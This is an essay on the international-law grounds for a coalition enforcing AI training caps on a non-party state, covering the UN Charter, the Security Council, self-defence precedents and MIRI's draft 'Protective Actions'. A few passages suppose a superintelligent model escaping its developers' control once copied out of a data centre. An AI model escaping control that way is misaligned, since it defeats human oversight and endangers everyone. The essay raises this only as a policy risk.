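# Enforcing limits on AI development without a treaty: the legal grounds and the precedents for unilateral action

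## The problem and the rules that apply

Several proposals in AI governance would have a group of states limit how far artificial intelligence may advance, and then hold the rest of the world to the same limit. But under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that joins no such treaty can ordinarily build what it likes on its own soil. A group that wants to stop such a government must find its authority outside the treaty, either in the Charter of the United Nations or in the unwritten rules that states follow as law. If neither provides that authority, the group can break the law and try to justify the breach.

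### The case of State R

Suppose a coalition of states has agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. State R is not a party to the agreement. It runs a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that proposals for AI limits use as a unit of measure. The coalition's intelligence services believe that R is training a model above the cap, but R refuses to let inspectors in.

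In version one, R is a small state without nuclear weapons. In version two, R has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body that can order sanctions or authorise force. Only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold such seats, and each can veto the Council's decisions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. By the paper's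 figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities.

An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues assume that chips achieve half of their top speed when they estimate training costs. If R's chips do the same, its data centre would pass the cap in under six hours and could complete a run about 130 times larger in a month. Sixteen chips would need about four years to reach the cap, which explains why the drafters chose such a small number.

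The coalition can learn a good deal about R from outside. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips by tracking the supply chain, monitoring power consumption and listening to whistleblowers. But the chips that train new models can also run existing ones for ordinary users, and inspectors would probably need continuing physical access, at least at first, to tell which the chips are doing. Without that access, the coalition can know that R is able to exceed the cap within a day, but can only infer whether it is doing so.

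### Why enforcement has become a question

A cap on AI development gains little time if it restrains only cautious developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that some developer outside the pause would eventually catch up.

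A few writers have extended this to enforcement against outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed the agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter any state from seeking AI dominance. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the coalition would deny AI chips to non-parties and disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed". The version published with the book would oblige parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against such development in non-party states, and contains an article on "Protective Actions". Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law".

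Companies that would be subject to limits have since begun calling for them too. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 and then published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI has in mind standards shared among developers, not a treaty. But once developers accept a limit, someone still has to decide what happens to those who ignore it.

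### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No treaty limits AI development, and nothing that governments announced between September and early December 2026 changed that. Some jurisdictions have binding AI laws, most notably the European Union. EU law regulates companies that do business in the EU, but it gives the EU no authority over what a foreign government trains at home.

In the United States, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models, check their own controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text allows that the measures might later become law. At a follow-up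 meeting in early December, the companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year and to convene the oversight committee by 31 January 2027, but no sanctions were added, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech outlet iDNES.cz.

At their September summit, the US and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, pointed out that the two sides have no shared definition of an AI incident, so neither knows when it must use the channel. According to the US Treasury Secretary, speaking on television, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the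 talks included this agreement. Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen understanding restricts which AI systems anyone may train.

Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of 20 countries and the EU issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", asking the UN to consider a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. At the Security Council that month, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI outright, as The Indian Express reported in *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

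On 9 November nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as a "diplomatic statement". The developers among them promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training. That promise is closer to a limit than anything in the White House accord. But the declaration has no penalty for a signatory who fails to act, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states at a summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year. The organisers did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules at the summit, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax in *„Omenirea trebuie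 să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

The only talks with a treaty in prospect were about autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject than AI development. Nearly 100 of the 128 states in the Geneva talks wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a text. According to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026), the talks were extended to 2028, and it remains open whether any eventual measures will be binding.

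So the coalition in the case of State R does not exist yet. The record also suggests that the version of the case with the United States and China outside the coalition deserves more attention. MIRI's plan has them leading it, but if the countries behind the September call formed a coalition now, those two states would be the first outsiders it faced. Both have nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto.

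### Sovereignty, consent and the Charter

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Foreign inspectors may not enter, and foreign police may not make arrests, unless the government agrees. Most of a state's obligations to other states also come from its own agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, so the coalition's cap does not bind R.

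But R has joined the UN Charter, as nearly every state has. Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Bombing the data centre or seriously threatening to bomb it would clearly fall under that ban. The Charter has two exceptions that matter here.

The first is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, or to help another that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". The defender must report to the Security Council at once, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary to meet the attack and proportionate to it. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Training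 a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so a lawyer who wanted to bring it under Article 51 would have to rely on one of two wider readings. Anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an attack that is about to happen, has respectable support. Most states reject preventive self-defence, which is force against a danger that may arise later.

The second exception is action by the Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures without force under Article 41, such as an embargo, and if those are or would be inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42. UN members have already agreed, in Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions. This is the only way to oblige R to admit inspectors without its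 further consent.

To act against the small state, the coalition needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. When R is itself a permanent member, the coalition also needs R not to use its veto. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), so R may veto Chapter VII measures aimed at itself. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could still recommend that members act against R, but it could not order them to, and a recommendation would not by itself make bombing lawful.

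### Pressure that stops short of force

A second rule, non-intervention, covers interference even when no force is used. Under the Court's judgment in the *Nicaragua* case, interference breaks this rule only if it is coercive and concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Persuasion, criticism and hard bargaining are not intervention.

The facts of that case show roughly which kinds of pressure on another state are unlawful. The United States had armed, trained and funded rebels against Nicaragua's government. The Court held that this support was unlawful intervention, and that arming and training the rebels, but not funding them, was also a use of force. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court declined to treat these measures as a breach of the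 non-intervention rule, though it found that the embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries.

Without any rule about AI, R seems free to decide what it trains in its own data centre. The legality of the coalition's measures then depends on whether they are coercive. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a chip embargo would probably be lawful if no trade agreement with R forbids it, but paying R's engineers to wreck the cooling system would be hard to defend. The law is unclear for measures between these two, because neither the Court nor states have settled how much economic harm amounts to coercion.

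### How unwritten law forms and changes

Customary international law binds states even if they have signed no treaty, so a coalition may hope that a customary rule against dangerous AI will one day bind R. Such a rule forms only if states behave consistently and do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Acting from habit or convenience is not enough. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969) the Court asked for practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For AI those would surely include the states with leading developers. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. As of late 2026 there is little practice of limiting AI development, and the American position counts against a rule.

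The same process can change the existing rules on force, but breaking a rule is not enough to change it. In *Nicaragua* the Court reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but defends its conduct by invoking an exception confirms the rule. If the state instead claims a new right, and other states share the claim in principle, the law may begin to change. What governments say after an airstrike therefore affects the law as much as the airstrike does. The ban on aggressive force is especially hard to change because it is a peremptory norm, which states may not depart from even by agreement and which only a later norm of the same rank can modify.

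### From protest to force

Lawyers sort a state's possible responses by what each requires in law. Applied to R, they form a ladder.

| Step | What the coalition might do | What makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Condemn R and demand access | Needs no special ground |
| Retorsion (an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation) | Stop selling chips, withdraw ambassadors | The coalition has made no promise to R that forbids it |
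| Countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful act, short of force) | Suspend R's rights under an existing trade treaty | R has first broken a duty of its own, and the aim is to make it stop |
| Force | Bomb the data centre | Self-defence or Security Council authority |

President Macron has already suggested a measure for the second step. In a message to the Barbados summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris declaration to gain market access (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A state that closes its market in this way acts lawfully unless its trade agreements require it to keep the market open.

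The plea of necessity is separate from the ladder. It is a narrow excuse for breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril, and it does not depend on wrongdoing by the other side. Countermeasures, the third step on the ladder, do depend on it. R never accepted the cap, so it cannot have breached it. Unless the coalition can identify some other duty that R has broken, it cannot use countermeasures, and the next step up is force.

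## The strict view: without consent there is no duty to admit inspectors

On the strictest reading of international law, the coalition has no legal claim against State R. R may train any AI it likes and turn inspectors away, and a state that bombed the data centre would be the only one breaking the law. Most of this reading is orthodox. Its defenders can accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that the danger does not change who may use force and that the coalition should take its case to the Security Council.

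### Why R has broken no rule

The argument starts from Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, under which the coalition's agreement cannot bind R without R's consent. Article 35 requires R to accept the obligation expressly and in writing, so attending a summit or keeping quiet is not enough. The coalition could try to secure R's acceptance by offering something in return, such as chips. Once R accepted, Article 37 would normally prevent it from withdrawing its acceptance on its own.

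Article 38 also leaves room for a treaty rule to become binding on states outside the treaty as customary law, but a cap on training runs is far from having that status.

The coalition might answer that some capabilities are too dangerous for states' usual freedom to apply. The United States made a similar complaint about Nicaragua's army, which it considered excessive and took as proof of aggressive intent. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (the *Nicaragua* case, 1986), the International Court of Justice declined to examine the complaint (para. 269). It held that no rules limit any sovereign state's armaments "other than such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned".

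The coalition's case is no stronger for data centres than for missiles. If R's computers count as armaments, paragraph 269 covers them. If they are ordinary industrial equipment, they fall under domestic policy, which the same judgment leaves to each state so long as it violates no international obligation. It would be odd if R needed its neighbours' permission to run computers but not to build missiles.

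The Court also considered whether a broken promise would have justified American force. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of breaking commitments to the Organization of American States, including one to hold free elections. The Court found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. It added that even a legal commitment would not have helped the United States, because Nicaragua had made it to the Organization and because a breach of that kind cannot justify force against a sovereign state. It also rejected the argument that force was justified to secure respect for human rights, holding that force "could not be the appropriate method to monitor or ensure such respect". R has made no promise, so the case for force against it is weaker still.

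Paragraph 269 has weaknesses as an authority. Its reasoning is a single sentence that cites no precedent, and the United States had withdrawn from the proceedings, so nobody argued the other side. It also concerns the size of a state's arsenal, not the damage an accident might do abroad. R may owe its neighbours a separate duty to prevent cross-border harm, but a breach of that duty would not in itself entitle them to bomb R.

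### Why the coalition may not use force

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) explain in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* that a threat of force is unlawful whenever the threatened act would be. An ultimatum threatening to bomb R unless it admitted inspectors would therefore break the Charter even if no attack followed.

The ban's status as a peremptory norm makes it hard for a coalition to add an exception for dangerous AI. Karimi (2026) writes in *Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs* that only the international community of states as a whole can modify such a norm, so a group of states cannot exempt itself, however large or well-meaning. Other states must also refuse to recognise the results of a breach and must cooperate to end them. Karimi infers that an attacker cannot use earlier unlawful attacks to justify a new one. He acknowledges that some scholars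 doubt the ban is peremptory, but most accept that it is, as does the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law.

### The route through the Security Council

A Security Council order to admit inspectors would be consistent with paragraph 269, because R accepted the duty to obey the Council when it joined the UN.

The Council can act before a danger is close. In 2004 the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of former ministers, diplomats and other senior figures, reviewed the law on force for the UN Secretary-General. Its report, *A More Secure World* (United Nations, 2004), concluded that Chapter VII allows the Council to approve any coercive action it considers necessary, including military action against a threat in the "more distant future". The Council could therefore act on a training run that had not yet harmed anyone.

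In R's case, the Security Council could find that the unmonitored training threatens the peace (Article 39) and order R to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. If R refused, the Council could cut off its supply of chips (Article 41) and, as a last resort, authorise an airstrike (Article 42). The coalition would have to supply the aircraft. The Charter's founders expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but Karimi notes that no state has ever made the necessary agreement, so the Council authorises willing states instead.

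The Council can also make rules that bind every state. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The drafters took several of these duties from a 1999 convention that had not yet entered into force, so states that had never joined the convention acquired many of its obligations. In principle the Council could impose the coalition's cap on all states in the same way.

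The second example is closer to AI because it concerns dangerous technology. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* begins with a finding that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. According to a briefing paper from Chatham House, a London research institute, this finding enabled the Council to make binding rules under Chapter VII. Several governments, including India and Pakistan, questioned whether fifteen states should legislate for the rest of the world, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

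An AI resolution could follow the same plan:

| Resolution 1540 | A possible AI resolution |
|---|---|
| Proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to the peace | Unmonitored training of AI above a set size is a threat to the peace |
| States must not support non-state actors who seek these weapons | States must not carry out or support such training, even in government laboratories |
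| States must outlaw the making and possession of these weapons by non-state actors | States must outlaw unlicensed training runs above the threshold |
| States must account for materials, secure them and control exports | States must register large data centres, account for AI chips and control exports |
| A committee reviews national reports, the first due within six months | A committee reviews national reports, and states must admit its inspectors |

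Some elements of AI oversight already have advocates at the UN Security Council, but the proposals are much milder than a cap on training or compulsory inspection. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Council to support licensing of the most advanced systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). At the same meeting Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

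The AI resolution would also have to go beyond resolution 1540 in two ways. First, resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The same definition would exclude R's government laboratories, and probably any private company that R had licensed. Second, the Council could define dangerous materials in resolution 1540 by referring to existing treaties and control lists, but no treaty defines a dangerous training run. The Council would have to set a compute threshold itself, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, and would need a way to adjust it as training methods improved. If each adjustment required a new resolution, any permanent member could block it.

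### The case against letting states decide for themselves

The High-level Panel also gave a policy reason for keeping these decisions with the Council. Kofi Annan, then United Nations Secretary-General, announced the panel in September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq. In a note on its report, he recalled the deep divisions among member states over threats and the use of force.

The panel accepted anticipatory self-defence if nothing else would stop the attack and the response is proportionate. It then considered preventive self-defence, using the example of a state that is acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons and that others suspect of hostile intent. Supporters of a preventive strike argue that the possible harm is too great to wait, and that an early strike may do less damage than a late one. The same argument applies almost unchanged to a data centre that might produce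 superintelligence.

The panel answered that a state with good arguments and evidence for a preventive attack should put them to the Council. If the Council declines to act, the state still has time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat is by definition not imminent. The panel considered a right of unilateral preventive attack too dangerous to the global order to accept: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

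If a grave but distant danger justified an attack, any government could bomb a data centre in California and quote AI leaders in its defence. Amodei told the Council in September that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Bengio told it that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). R could use the coalition's own reasoning against any coalition member that kept a large AI laboratory, and it might have better evidence about that member than the coalition has about R.

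The claim that there will always be time is less convincing for AI. A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years, and inspectors or satellites may notice several stages of it. R's data centre could pass the cap in under six hours. If the danger arose during training, it could go from distant to present before the Council had met. A defender of the strict view can reply that the coalition should have gone to the Council while R was buying the chips and building the data centre, which took much longer. That is fair on timing, but at that stage the coalition would know only what R was able to do, and the panel wanted credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent" before anyone used force.

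### The veto

The main objection is that the lawful route may fail. In version two of the case, R can veto it. In version one, R needs only one permanent member to block it, either out of friendship or because that member dislikes the precedent.

The permanent members disagree widely on AI. At the September meeting Britain sought a single set of global standards and France an international framework. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected international control and said that concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He had taken the same line on global governance before the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, but its ambassador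 warned against an "us-vs-them clique" in technology. Russia's ambassador to the UN has said that he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

Resolution 1540 is only a partly reassuring precedent. The United States circulated its draft among the five permanent members for months before the Council's elected members or the public could discuss it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. The five could agree because the duties were aimed at terrorists and smugglers and did not restrict their own arsenals. A general cap on AI, however, would restrict American and Chinese developers first. A resolution against R alone might have a better chance, since the United States could vote to restrain a rival's small ally without accepting limits at home,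 but the rival would have as much reason to veto it.

Defenders of the strict view reply that the veto is a deliberate part of the system. The High-level Panel called it anachronistic, but recognised that it had reassured the most powerful members that the UN would protect their interests. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so in version two the veto prevents the Council from authorising an attack on a nuclear power, where enforcement could do the most harm. The panel counted "literally hundreds" of uses of force in the UN's first 44 years, often in violation of the Charter, while the Council was paralysed. It still concluded that states should repair the Council rather than look for another source of authority.

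### The General Assembly as a way around the veto

The General Assembly created a partial remedy in 1950, during the Korean War, after the Soviet Union began blocking the Council. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly may take up a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Any nine Council members can vote to call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto that vote. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, such as an embargo on chip exports to R.

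Only the Security Council can order such measures, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962. Uniting for Peace provides for the Assembly to recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not a mere threat to the peace. R's data centre would be a threat at most, so even a united Assembly could not use this procedure, under its terms, to recommend an airstrike. States also do not always comply with the Assembly's recommendations. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine after 141 states voted in an emergency session in March 2022 to demand that it do so.

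The coalition might not get the votes either. Assembly recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the states voting for or against. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a much weaker text by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text was a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. It won 58 per cent of the votes cast, which was enough in committee but twelve votes short of two-thirds. The vote is a poor measure of support for limits on AI, because the European Union objected to the draft even though its leaders had called for control of advanced AI in September. But it suggests that states that want AI rules can still split over who proposes them.

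### Winning R's consent

If the Council and the Assembly both fail, the strict view allows the coalition to use only lawful pressure and persuasion. This has worked before, at least in part. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic power, and the Soviet Union refused. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) recounts that President Eisenhower then offered states peaceful nuclear technology in 1953 in return for giving up the pursuit of the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed four years later. Chesterman attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states both to states' own choices and to the inspections that verify them.

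The coalition could offer R a similar exchange. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, suggests giving states that accept limits access to the most advanced AI systems. He also advises any small founding group to open its agreement to every state, since outsiders are otherwise likely to see it as illegitimate and stay away. But he points out that the Agency's statute took more than ten years to negotiate after the first UN discussions, and he doubts that states will have that long with AI. If he is right, R could finish its training run while the coalition was still negotiating by the lawful route.

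## The view that self-defence covers dangerous AI projects

Supporters of a wider right of self-defence start from the risk that R finishes first. They accept that force needs a basis in the UN Charter and look for one in Article 51. They argue that every country may defend itself against a project that could kill people in every country, wherever the project is and whatever treaties the host government has signed. They have to show that a state may act before the harm arrives and that the harm would be an armed attack. Most of the debate is about timing, but the armed attack requirement is harder to meet.

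### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the view. Its parties would recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere on earth threatens them all. The article invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the "scale and speed" of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

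On that basis, any party could take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, including one outside the agreement. These could be cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. The party would need credible evidence that the target was working to develop or deploy superintelligence, or intended to do so imminently. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

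The draft also requires a party that acts to reduce harm to civilians where practical, and forbids it to use the action to take territory or change a regime. At the start, or as soon as security permits, the party must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has passed.

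Nobody has to approve a strike in advance, but an Executive Council reviews it afterwards. If the Council finds the strike unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions on the party responsible. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so each would help judge its own strikes. The companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead gives the review to a council of fifteen that decides by majority.

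The companion version also makes the evidence requirement much easier to meet. Under its definitions, the parties must assume that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. Evidence that R had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be enough, whatever R was trying to build. Leaving the agreement would not protect a state, because both versions allow Protective Actions against former parties.

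The parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or as a justification for force, but R has made no such promise. It could call the bombing of its data centre an armed attack, defend itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter and ask its allies for help. The agreement cannot take that right away from R, nor can it give the coalition a new right to use force. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties. The parties could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own soil, but they cannot consent for R. A strike on R under Article XII is therefore lawful only where Article 51 would allow it without the agreement.

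The drafters, who disclaim expertise in international law, cite Chapter VII of the Charter and UN sanctions on Iran, both of which depend on the Security Council. They also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its failure to cooperate with UN inspectors. Of their precedents, only the 2025 strikes on Iran, which Israel and the United States defended as self-defence, bear directly on Article 51. The drafters' case therefore depends on how early the law of self-defence lets a state act.

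### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

Lawyers usually begin a discussion of self-defence with the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer. In December 1837 it was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada, who held an island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed into New York State at night, seized the boat, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died in the raid.

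Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that it had done nothing excessive. In 1842 Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this standard but maintained that Britain had met it. He expressed regret that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster let the matter rest.

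Webster also said Britain would need to prove that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the British could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat without destroying it would not have been enough. The coalition would have trouble proving anything similar about R. It has had time to deliberate while asking R for access, and it could still try to stop the supply of chips.

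Webster's kind of emergency does not arise when R passes the training cap either. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a cautious limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by their figures, had already exceeded that limit without causing a catastrophe. They expect better algorithms to make the same amount of training produce more capable systems over time. That is a good reason for a low cap, but it does not make every run above it an emergency.

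The *Caroline* is also an imperfect precedent for acting early, because the rebels were already fighting when the British attacked. Some lawyers argue that the Charter replaced Webster's standard with a stricter one, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. Many governments and scholars still accept anticipatory self-defence within roughly Webster's limits.

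Whether self-defence is anticipatory or preventive depends on how far the attacker's preparations have gone. An attack on R's missiles would be anticipatory if R had fuelled them and ordered a launch, but preventive if R were only building missiles that it might fire one day. Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the word "pre-emptive", which can mean either. But the draft clearly covers preventive attacks, because it includes "precursor steps" among the dangerous activities that may justify action. The coalition could therefore strike long before anyone had built a superintelligence.

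### The last window of opportunity

Webster's standard is hard to apply to attacks that come without warning. A terrorist cell may disappear into a city weeks before it acts, and a cyberattack may take seconds. Some lawyers therefore judge imminence by whether the defender will have another chance to stop the attack, instead of by how soon the attack will come. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, says a state may act if its opponent is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance of effective self-defence unless it acts now. Australia adopted the same test in 2017.

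Supporters of action against R have a good argument that the last chance for a useful strike could come during training, before the model had done anything hostile. A data centre with 100,000 chips is a large, fixed target, but a finished model is a file that R can copy to other computers. If the model were a superintelligence, the coalition might have no effective defence against it once it had escaped.

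The argument fails because the coalition would still have to show that R was clearly committed to an attack, and R has committed itself only to training a model. It may want to sell the model, use it for defence, or gain prestige. Even if R's government were careless about the risk of a catastrophe, that would not mean it was planning to cause one.

It is also hard to know when the window will close. R could pass the cap in under six hours, so once the data centre was running, any day might be the coalition's last chance to stop it. To be safe, the coalition would have to strike by the time the building was finished. Without the requirement of a committed attacker, the last-window test would therefore permit the preventive war it was meant to exclude.

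### Bethlehem's factors

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2012. His sixteen principles concern attacks by non-state actors, particularly terrorist groups. They list five factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent, and other circumstances can also count. A state need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking the attack is imminent. American, British and Australian officials drew on the list in 2016 and 2017.

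The table applies the factors to R, assuming for the moment that a catastrophe caused by its AI would count as an armed attack.

| Bethlehem's factor | Applied to State R |
|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | Potentially catastrophic, but nobody can say which training run would create the danger |
| Probability of an attack | Unknown for this run, and disputed for AI development in general |
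| Whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity | No, because R has attacked nobody |
| Likely scale of the harm | As great as any harm can be, if the worst forecasts are right |
| Whether there will be other chances to act effectively with less collateral harm | Probably before training, and possibly none afterwards |

R fails the continuing-pattern test but easily passes the scale test. The outcome depends on how far scale can make up for an uncertain probability. Supporters can argue from expected harm. If R's project had a one per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about 80 million. An ordinary invasion would be far more likely to cause deaths but would cause far fewer.

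The coalition would need an estimate of the risk from R's project, but the experts' estimates cover the work of all developers over many years. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from future advances in AI. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The coalition would also have to explain why R's training was more dangerous than similar work in its own countries.

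Bethlehem did not say how to weigh the probability of an attack against its scale, and a test based on expected harm alone would justify force too often. Existing nuclear arsenals carry some chance of a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people, but states do not generally claim that an established nuclear power's possession of them is an imminent armed attack. R's AI might be worse because no government could control it. That difference matters, but it also means there is no attacker, and Bethlehem's list depends on one. He was writing about groups that intended violence, many of which had already carried it out.

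Bethlehem's principles also have less support among governments than their use by the United States, Britain and Australia might suggest. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, has insisted that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. If the coalition relied on his principles, many governments would reject the legal test even if they agreed that the AI project was dangerous.

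### Can there be an armed attack without an attacker?

The case for self-defence depends on whether the coalition fears R or R's AI. If R intends to use the AI to disable its rivals' defences, the situation is familiar in law, with the AI as a weapon and R as the attacker. Training the AI would normally count as preparation for an attack, but the coalition might make a respectable case if it had proof that R had decided to attack as soon as the model was ready.

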